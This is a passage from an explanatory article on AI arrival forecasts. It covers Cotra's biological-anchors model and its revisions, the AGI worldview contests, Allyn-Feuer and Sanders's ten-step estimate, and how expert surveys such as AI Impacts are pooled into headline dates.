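| 10.7× (measured later) | 1.0 | 3 | 12 |

Because computing power grows exponentially, a forecaster can misjudge the computing power required by a factor of a thousand and still miss the date by only 5 to 12 years. An error in the growth rate matters more, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. At 3.6× a year, growing 12 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3's level would take until about 2042. Cotra's median was later because she didn't expect spending to keep rising so quickly.

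### What came out in 2020

Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, a median of 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Her spreadsheet actually gave a median of 2053, which she rounded. Simon and Vasco collected the alternatives that she thought somebody could also defend:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
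| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Cotra found both 2040 and 2090 plausible as medians for the arrival date, each with a wide distribution. The two years are not the ends of an interval that probably contains that date.

The calculation also gives the date when a developer could afford the training run, which Cotra treated as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. A developer might need several more years after that to find the right data and training methods. Cotra didn't try to model outside events that might halt AI research, such as war or regulation, so the 2050 forecast is partly conditional on no such event happening.

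### Bounding and pinpointing

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of this method but relied on it anyway. He conceded that nobody was likely to build transformative AI through one enormous run of blind trial and error, and that computing power probably wasn't the only obstacle. Climate scientists can pinpoint a best guess for future temperatures because they try to include every major influence, but Cotra had left out factors that were almost certain to matter. Karnofsky therefore used her work to bound timelines, that is, to judge what probabilities a reasonable person could defend.

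He accepted any probability from 25% to 75% for transformative AI by 2060. On Cotra's projections, developers would by then be "swimming in compute", able to pay for some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to work on everything else. He accepted a range from one third to 90% for 2100. He had little sympathy with estimates below 10% or above 50% for 2036, because every argument he had heard for such an early date required several uncertain things to go right.

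The method gives much stronger grounds for ruling out a late date than an early one. If computing power becomes extremely plentiful, a sceptic has to explain what else will hold AI back for decades. But a better algorithm could make the huge training runs unnecessary, as Karnofsky acknowledged, and AI could then arrive early. His 50% ceiling for 2036 has held up worst. By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo both put the probability of AI that equals top experts by 2036 above 50%.

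### Why 2050 became 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI to about 2040, which had been her most aggressive plausible median two years earlier. She now gave it a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She calculated that raising her probability for 2036 from an earlier 15% to 35% required what she had learned since to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

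Her most important reason was that by 2022 she thought an AI would only need to automate most of the work of AI research. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If human researchers needed another ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made them ten times faster would reduce that to one year. She also doubted that the first such systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

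This led her to give significant weight to the computation needed for a language model enlarged to about the size of a brain. Such a model has a horizon of around one second, whereas her old short-horizon anchor averaged 32 seconds. In the formula above, this lowers the computation needed by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which makes the date roughly three to six years earlier. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this makes the date another two to four years earlier. Other reasons are harder to convert into years. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected, and profitable AI products might attract more investment in research.

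Some evidence favored a later date. Cotra was surprised that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study had also shown that training data should grow in proportion to model size, which meant more data than she had assumed. One commenter found it strange that this should delay transformative AI, since developers could use the finding to train better models for the same money. This is a good objection. The study implied a delay only because Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain. A forecaster who fixed the level of performance instead would have moved the date earlier.

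Cotra acknowledged other influences on her numbers. A large revision would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a motive to revise her estimates slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short.

### The drop after 2040

Readers soon noticed something odd in the four probabilities. Cotra had also mentioned a 10% chance by about 2026, and together the figures imply these rates:

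| Period | Percentage points per year | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 3.75 | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 1 | 2.2% |

One commenter objected to the fall in Cotra's forecast from 3.75 percentage points a year to 1. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040, her figures would imply only a 20% chance of it in the following decade, and he expected that he would put the chance much higher. The hazard rate, which is the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened already, is the fairer measure, but it still falls by almost two thirds.

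Cotra replied that developers were in a spending boom. They could raise spending quickly because it had started low, and each year's increase improved the odds of producing transformative AI. If the boom didn't produce it, spending would reach tens of billions of dollars sometime in the 2040s or 2050s and become hard to increase, and progress would then slow.

Cotra's method supports a drop of about this size. When spending stops growing, an order of magnitude takes 4.2 years instead of 1.8, so progress towards the requirement slows by more than half. A drop also makes statistical sense because every year without transformative AI makes it more likely that the people who expected it soon were wrong about how to build it. Cotra wrote that if most of her models were wrong, she would go back to simple priors and her probability would climb very slowly to 75%.

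The sudden drop in 2040 is harder to defend. As the commenter replied, Cotra would have to be pretty sure that spending growth slows right around then. If the slowdown were instead equally likely to come at any time between 2040 and 2050, with a hazard rate of 6.3% before it and 2.2% after, the yearly probabilities would decline gradually and the chance of transformative AI by 2050 would be about 68%, not 60%. Cotra acknowledged that her figures would shift if she thought about them longer. The dip between 2026 and 2030 looks like another effect of choosing round numbers separately, and one reader suggested removing it by moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028.

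### How the anchors fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach because he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new way of building AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. In Astral Codex Ten's assessment, no such method had appeared by 2026, and growth in computing power had driven progress. But Yudkowsky's argument that 2050 was too late has held up well. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would replace it with something better.

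The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He added that Cotra had little evidence for her forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had acknowledged this, writing that she had spent less time on that forecast than on any other main component.

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. A 2025 comparison by John Crox, which Astral Codex Ten reports, found that she had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but that algorithms had become about 200% more efficient each year, not 30% as she had expected. She had relied mainly on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She then lowered that rate because researchers can improve faster on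 a narrow, well-defined test than on the many skills a transformative model would need. Measured in doublings, her adjustment accounts for less than a third of the shortfall. The rest arose because the study tracked a fairly easy task, and later research found much faster progress on hard ones.

At the measured growth rate, 12 orders of magnitude take 12 years instead of 22. Correcting only the algorithmic part of the rate gives 13 years. In 2023, Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. That result assumes that developers can keep increasing computation at the recent pace.

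Marius Hobbhahn, who reviewed Cotra's work, had identified why the original distribution left so little room for this. Cotra gave a wide range for the computation required but used single values for important growth rates. At the pace she expected, the ten years between the 12-year and 22-year waits are equivalent to an error of more than five orders of magnitude in the computation required.

### What Cotra has said since

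Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and her recent forecasts start from those measurements instead of the brain. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field.

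She also forecast that by December the best AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March that looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had already reached about 12 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She kept her 10% estimate for automated AI research and thought it much more likely within three to five years, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled out its happening soon. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in November 2026 she read METR's new study of Anthropic as a sign that the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

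## 2043: a contest date broken into required steps

The organisers of a prize contest chose the year 2043 in advance, whereas Cotra calculated her date of 2050. Everyone who answered the contest question supplied only a probability.

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead (2022) gave a 20% chance that someone would develop AGI by 1 January 2043 and a 60% chance by 1 January 2100. An entrant would earn $500,000 for moving the 2043 figure to 10% or 45%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

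Beckstead gave no reason for choosing 2043. He referred to the period as "the next 20 years", and the contest was due to close in late December 2022, so he probably just counted forward, as Karnofsky had done to reach 2036.

Beckstead did give reasons for the 20%, which he described as a blend of intuitive models. One starting point was Davidson's 8% by 2036. He also expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving over the next few decades but was less sure about later ones, so his yearly probability fell to about half its initial level by 2100, with a long tail after that. If it fell in a straight line, it would start at about 1.04 percentage points a year and reach 0.52 in 2100. The first 20 years would then add up to 19%, close to his 20%, and his median would fall around 2082, roughly 40 years after the date he was asking about.

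FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and the Future Fund's staff resigned. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) promised a replacement that November. When Open Philanthropy (2023) launched it, with $225,000 in prizes, it kept the date and again gave no reason for it. It hoped that people who had started work for the first contest would publish that work, which was a practical reason to keep the question unchanged. The judges, an anonymous panel of employees, gave probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranging from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures for which Beckstead had offered half a million dollars.

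### Ten steps to 0.4%

One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, put the probability at 0.4%, far below that range. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a physicist with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, was an engineer at OpenAI. Both expected stunning progress in AI by 2043 and thought AGI would probably arrive eventually.

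Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's number depends heavily on what they were forecasting. Open Philanthropy had defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that does most human work for under $25 an hour and is already in large-scale use by 2043. They reasoned that an AI could design one deadly virus without being cheap or versatile, so Open Philanthropy must have specified cheap, versatile AI because it was concerned with AI doing work in bulk. Neither self-driving vehicles that replaced every human driver nor a superhuman AGI too expensive for ordinary jobs would meet this standard. The contest's wording doesn't clearly require large-scale use, so their standard was probably stricter than the organisers'.

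They then listed ten events that all had to happen, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

$$P(S_1,\dots,S_{10})=P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times\cdots\times P(S_{10}\mid S_1,\dots,S_9).$$

The vertical bar means "given". The last column of the table is a recalculation with every step's chance of failure cut in half.

| Required by 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Product so far | Failure halved |
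|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 70% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 80% |
| A massive expansion of chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 85% |
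| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% | 97.5% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | | **12%** |

The requirement on running costs lowers the probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the $10^{15}$ in Cotra's calculation. They thought an AGI might need up to 10,000 times more or less than that, with a 20% chance that this range was too narrow. They also estimated that current computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected hardware improvements to make up no more than about two of those within 15 years.

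Success in the earlier steps makes some of the later ones less likely. A government that sees a rival invent AGI may fear for its exports and its military position, and may start a war. Voters whose jobs are at risk may demand regulation. An expensive superintelligent AGI might advise people to slow down.

The product is very sensitive to moderate changes in the probabilities. Cutting every step's chance of failure by a quarter gives 2.9%, about seven times the original answer, and halving it gives 12%, which is within the judges' range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to enter their own numbers and predicted that readers would struggle to get above 10%. They also admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to produce a low one. Their steps have a geometric mean of 58%. A mean of 79% would give 10%, and a mean of 85% would give Beckstead's 20%, although the difference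 between 58% and 85% on any single step would look like an ordinary disagreement.

### Objections to the multiplication

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named this danger the multiple-stage fallacy. By listing enough stages, a forecaster can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen. A standard example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", in which Nate Silver badly underestimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. One commenter on the paper replied that a couple of examples don't establish a fallacy, and that people routinely multiply stages to estimate how many potential customers will buy something. The formula itself is correct, but critics complained that the probabilities weren't properly conditional and that some of the steps weren't necessary.

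Conditional probabilities are hard to estimate when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast. If it is, each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and if not, each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 48% chance overall, and multiplying five of these gives 2.5%. But the true chance that all five succeed is 18%, because each success is evidence that progress is fast. Once four steps have succeeded, the fifth has an 88% chance. A forecaster who can't quite imagine the first four succeeding will give the fifth a probability much closer to 48%.

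One commenter thought the paper's technical steps were related in this way because better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and better robot control all look like parts of one trend. Sanders agreed that the steps were strongly correlated but said that he and Allyn-Feuer had allowed for it. Their 46% estimate for chip production, for example, assumed success on the earlier steps and would have been much lower without it. This is the right kind of adjustment, but it doesn't show that 46% is high enough.

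Other estimates clearly weren't conditioned properly on the earlier steps. The war estimate relied largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Yet the fifth step assumes that chip production expands enormously, which would probably make Taiwan matter less. When a commenter raised this, Sanders called it a great criticism and conceded that the paper may have relied too much on where factories are today. The commenter also pointed out that heavy regulation would slow work on algorithms and hardware. If those steps have succeeded, governments probably didn't regulate heavily.

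The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected more fundamentally that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Efficient algorithms reduce the need for chips, and a very capable AI can manage with clumsy robots. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above average and answering $1/2^5$, or 3%, because each number has a 50% chance of being above its own average. The right answer is 50%. Sanders replied that the paper had used conditional probabilities, but this doesn't answer the objection. In Christiano's example, 3% is the correct probability that all five numbers are above average, but the question was about their sum.

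The list is also one-sided, because five of its ten steps cover events that could delay AGI and none covers events that could speed it up. A commenter proposed an international race, scientific breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom as events that could speed it up. If each has a 5% chance of bringing AGI by the deadline in a world that would otherwise miss it, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable. However, 5% may be too high, because in many of the worlds that miss the deadline AGI would otherwise arrive decades late, as the commenter recognised.

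Christiano also objected that wars and depressions delay AGI rather than prevent it, so a forecaster should add up the delays. Sanders answered that the paper's figures were already the chances of avoiding a delay *beyond 2043*. He and his co-author thought that AGI, if it came by then, would most likely come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline. The reply is fair, but it makes the derailment estimates depend on how pessimistic the technical ones are. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 should also raise the chances of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics and depressions, since AGI would still arrive before 2043 after a five-year delay. Readers who changed only the steps they disagreed with would therefore have changed the final probability too little.

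### How much of the gap is the definition

Sanders said that they would have given higher probabilities for AGI merely as smart as humans, or for AI that more than doubled world economic output. Dropping the requirements for low running costs, robots and mass production raises the product of their probabilities from 0.4% to 9%. Also dropping the requirement to learn faster than humans raises it to 23%. These figures are only a rough guide to how much higher their estimates would have been, because they estimated the remaining steps on the assumption that the dropped ones had succeeded.

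Beckstead gave his 20% for a looser definition. His standard example was also AI that could do any job for $25 an hour, but he counted any AI that transformed the world to a comparable degree, even if it couldn't replace people in every job. So the fiftyfold gap between 20% and 0.4% greatly exaggerates how much he disagreed with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders about the pace of progress.

Christiano called the contest's definition "relatively extreme" and preferred to forecast economic impact. But he and Sanders both said their biggest disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself. Christiano expected AI that could automate research and development to bring both AGI and the automation of physical work much closer. If he is right, even the contest's strict definition might be met soon after a looser one.

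Sanders doubted that automating research would have such a large effect. OpenAI had about 400 employees at the time, and automating half their work would be like having 800, which he didn't consider path-breaking. Companies could already hire many more clever people for AI research but chose not to, so he thought the real constraints were money and computing power. One commenter replied that an AI worker could work around the clock, copy itself and pass on what it had learned. Sanders admitted that his argument was "pretty squishy" and hard to quantify.

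Sanders made a related point about a different forecast, which dated transformative AGI to when developers would have enough computing power to train it. He saw a "giant missing link" between training an AGI and transforming the economy, because the first AGI would quite likely be very expensive. The same criticism applies to Cotra, who used the date when a developer could afford the training run.

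Other contestants thought AGI by 2043 was far more likely. One entrant for the Future Fund prize put the chance at 80%, partly because he expected new learning algorithms to solve the remaining fundamental problems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't win a prize from Open Philanthropy, but that is little evidence about whether their estimate was right. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges sometimes rewarded clear arguments for conclusions they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners from the 135 submissions. One of the two first prizes went to another sceptical paper, which argued that investors weren't expecting AGI within 30 years.

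### The steps in 2026

By autumn 2026, almost a fifth of the 20 years had passed. The 60% estimate for algorithms now looks too low. In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that nobody had the algorithms and data for AGI, though he considered estimates above 60% completely reasonable. Since then, Claude Opus 4.6 has succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours.

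This is weaker evidence about learning. Sanders argued that AI had mastered Go so quickly because a computer can easily simulate the game and score the result, while companies developing self-driving cars have to collect expensive experience on real roads. Much of software engineering is closer to Go, since a computer can run a program and check the output. Progress in software engineering doesn't show that an AI could quickly learn to be an excellent swimming instructor, to use Sanders's example, because it is hard to imagine an AI practising on thousands of children at once.

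The 16% for running costs has probably fared worst. Christiano had already challenged the estimate of the brain's computing power behind it. If driving uses just 1% of the brain, that estimate implies that driving takes at least $10^{18}$ operations a second, but he put existing self-driving cars nearer $10^{14}$. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his mind, because the cars still coped badly with unfamiliar situations. But he acknowledged that the paper should have modelled how quickly AGI's computing needs would fall. Astral Codex Ten reports a yearly gain of about 200% in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, as much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from 15 years of better hardware. That gain was in training AI, not in running it, so the comparison is only suggestive.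 Sanders estimated that lowering the brain figure by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step, which alone would raise the final answer only to between 0.65% and 0.9%.

This evidence has little bearing on robots. Sanders noted that many people around the world would operate robots remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly any company employs them to do so. This suggests that robot bodies are inadequate even when a human controls them.

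The evidence on AI research favours Christiano. If Cotra is right that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", automation is already speeding up research at a leading company. Sanders's argument about limited computing power could still apply later.

It is too early to learn much about the derailments. If the 30% risk from war is spread evenly over 20 years, four years without such a war raise the probability of avoiding one only from 70% to 75%. Reaching 2043 without transformative AGI may not do much to show which forecast was better either, since that outcome is only about 1.25 times as likely under a forecast of 0.4% as under one of 20%. Sanders offered a test for 2030. If self-driving cars can quickly learn the roads and rules of new countries by then, he would see that as a strong reason to expect AGI sooner, and if they still struggle in crowded car parks,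 as a reason to expect it later.

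## 2042, 2047 and 2050: dates read off expert surveys

Contestants in the worldview contests started with a year and gave a probability for it. Analysts of large surveys instead derive the year by combining hundreds or thousands of answers into one probability curve and finding the date at which it reaches 50%, which may be a date that hardly any respondent gave.

The best-known dates of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey gave a date of 2047, and the next one, with answers from December 2024, gave 2042.

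### Who answered, and about what

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the first survey invited 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the response rate was 15%, and the project tried to keep people with strong opinions from dominating by paying respondents about $50 each and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

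The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the December 2024 round drew 2,052 replies from 19,874 invitations, a rate of about 10%. AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed 1,580 responses. It published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

The known biases in the sample probably make the dates slightly too late. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who responded expected advanced AI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

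Respondents forecast one of two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service.

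| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come before HLMI or at about the same time, yet respondents in 2024 put it 56 years later. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people continuing in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not be thinking carefully. The first explanation would mean respondents overlooked the instruction about being human.

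The questions also differ in two smaller ways. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which makes 2042 and 2047 conditional forecasts. Respondents considered full automation only after forecasting the automation of several particular occupations, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of half a century.

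### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. It asked a random half of respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw answers from the 2023 survey. These are the medians for HLMI, with the waits converted into calendar years:

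| What respondents received | Median answer |
|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years (2028) |
| 50% chance | 20 years (2043) |
| 90% chance | 50 years (2073) |
| 10 years (2033) | 10% |
| 20 years (2043) | 30% |
| 40 years (2063) | 50% |

The median respondent asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it 30% by then and 50% by 2063. AI Impacts assigned people to the two wordings at random, so the wording must account for nearly all of this 20-year difference, which is four times the change in the headline date between 2023 and 2024.

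Survey respondents who were asked how many years it would take for full automation of labour to have a 50% chance of happening gave a median answer of 70 years. Those asked for its probability within 50 years gave a median of only 10%.

Neither wording is obviously the right one, so AI Impacts reasonably combines the answers to both. The 2047 date is therefore partly a compromise, and a survey using only one wording would have reported a noticeably different year from the same population.

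### From answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a probability with a year, such as 50% by 2045. To compare people who had answered different questions, AI Impacts fitted a complete curve to each person's points, using a skewed distribution called a gamma distribution. It then averaged the probabilities across the curves for every year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) applies this method to 1,714 forecasts of HLMI. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

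Adamczewski found the curve fitting crude, but the pooled result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma distributions with curves that matched every answer exactly. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. For one respondent, who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve implied a 99.98% chance.

The averaging makes more difference, because a minority of respondents can move the average probability a long way. Averaging their years instead would not work, since a few enormous answers would dominate the result. Among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median wait was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because nobody can answer more than 100%.

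Adamczewski found that, for every milestone he examined, the mean of the experts' probabilities starts higher than the median and ends lower. It starts higher because a few people expect AI very soon, and ends lower because a few think it may never come. Suppose three experts give a milestone chances of 2%, 10% and 60% by 2040, and 30%, 95% and 100% by 2080. The mean rises from 24% to 75%, while the median rises from 10% to 95%. The median curve is steeper and so looks more confident, although both curves come from the same forecasts.

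He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If one person gives 10% and another lowers their estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric result falls from 3.2% to 1%. Some theorists prefer the method for this reason. It failed here because many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer determines the result for the whole group.

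Adamczewski chose the median, mostly for convenience, and said he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He was more confident in another change, pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations and giving each question equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
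| Full automation of labour, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's combination, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper has 2116 for the 50% date in the second row.)

The combined median is 26 years later than 2047. Almost all of this difference comes from adding the question about occupations, because the choice between mean and median has little effect on the 50% date. Adamczewski argued that the two questions describe practically the same event, and that leaving them separate lets readers pick whichever answer suits them. In a small check of papers that cited the survey, he found seven that reported either date, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

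His argument explains how 2047 became the survey's date, but if respondents misunderstood one of the two questions, averaging the answers to get 2073 carries their error into the result. Someone who believes the question about tasks was clearer can reasonably keep using 2047, provided they mention that answers to a nearly equivalent question put the date in the next century.

### How far the experts disagree

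Even a well-chosen median would hide most of what the respondents believe. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%, and by 2103 at between 25% and 100%.

The answers about occupations are especially polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gives probabilities close to 0% and another close to 100%, so a pooled probability near the middle matches few respondents' views.

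AI Impacts' earlier charts drew a narrow 95% band around the average curve. The band shows how precisely a sample of this size measures the average, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Adamczewski recommends quoting at least two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and never the median year alone.

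Surveying ten times as many researchers would shrink the statistical error in the 2047 estimate, but it wouldn't make them agree or remove the 20-year effect of question wording. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting, partly because policymakers have to guess about the future anyway, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be in the room.

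### 2050, if AGI arrives this century

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a smaller standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that, in every non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is easier in most respects than HLMI, which includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than people. Yet the experts' median for AGI was 2050, eight years later than the HLMI date from December 2024. Since they also answered after another 16 months of rapid progress, the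 two groups evidently differ in more than their definitions.

The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in answer to a separate question the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the medians gives rough overall chances for the experts' other dates as well:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
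| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their implied chance of AGI by 2047 is also about 40%.

These products are only approximate, because the panelist with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, assuming it comes before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. Other answers with the same two medians would give a median above 40%. An exact figure requires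 multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

Another result from the same round shows how much the method of pooling answers can matter. The institute asked experts how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that compares technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance to an impact on the level of agriculture and 11% to one on the level of the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance of transformative AI on Muehlhauser's definition, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The two figures may differ partly because AI could transform the world without meeting the institute's standard for AGI. But the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, and Adamczewski's analysis suggests that means will be higher than medians for early dates whenever a minority expects AI very soon.

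### Forecasts that people can revise at any time

Metaculus, a forecasting website, pools predictions that people can enter or revise at any time, so its dates reflect news much sooner than a survey that takes almost two years to publish. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

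The later of these dates is 18 years before the institute's 2050, and the difference between the two Metaculus questions again shows how much a forecast date depends on the milestone. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, likewise found that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, well before the 2047 estimate from AI Impacts, the latest large survey it covered.

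Participants choose whether to take part, and people who expect AI soon may be keener to forecast it. The group also changes over time, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that this alone can move a pooled date, even if nobody has changed their mind. The 13-year drop in AI Impacts' date between 2022 and 2023 may also reflect a change in respondents, since the project expanded from two publication venues to six over the same period.

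A small poll from October 2026 gives even earlier dates. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, of whom 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore three to five years. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that a looser definition can produce earlier dates. Cybernews required only that a system match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

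### How the panels have done so far

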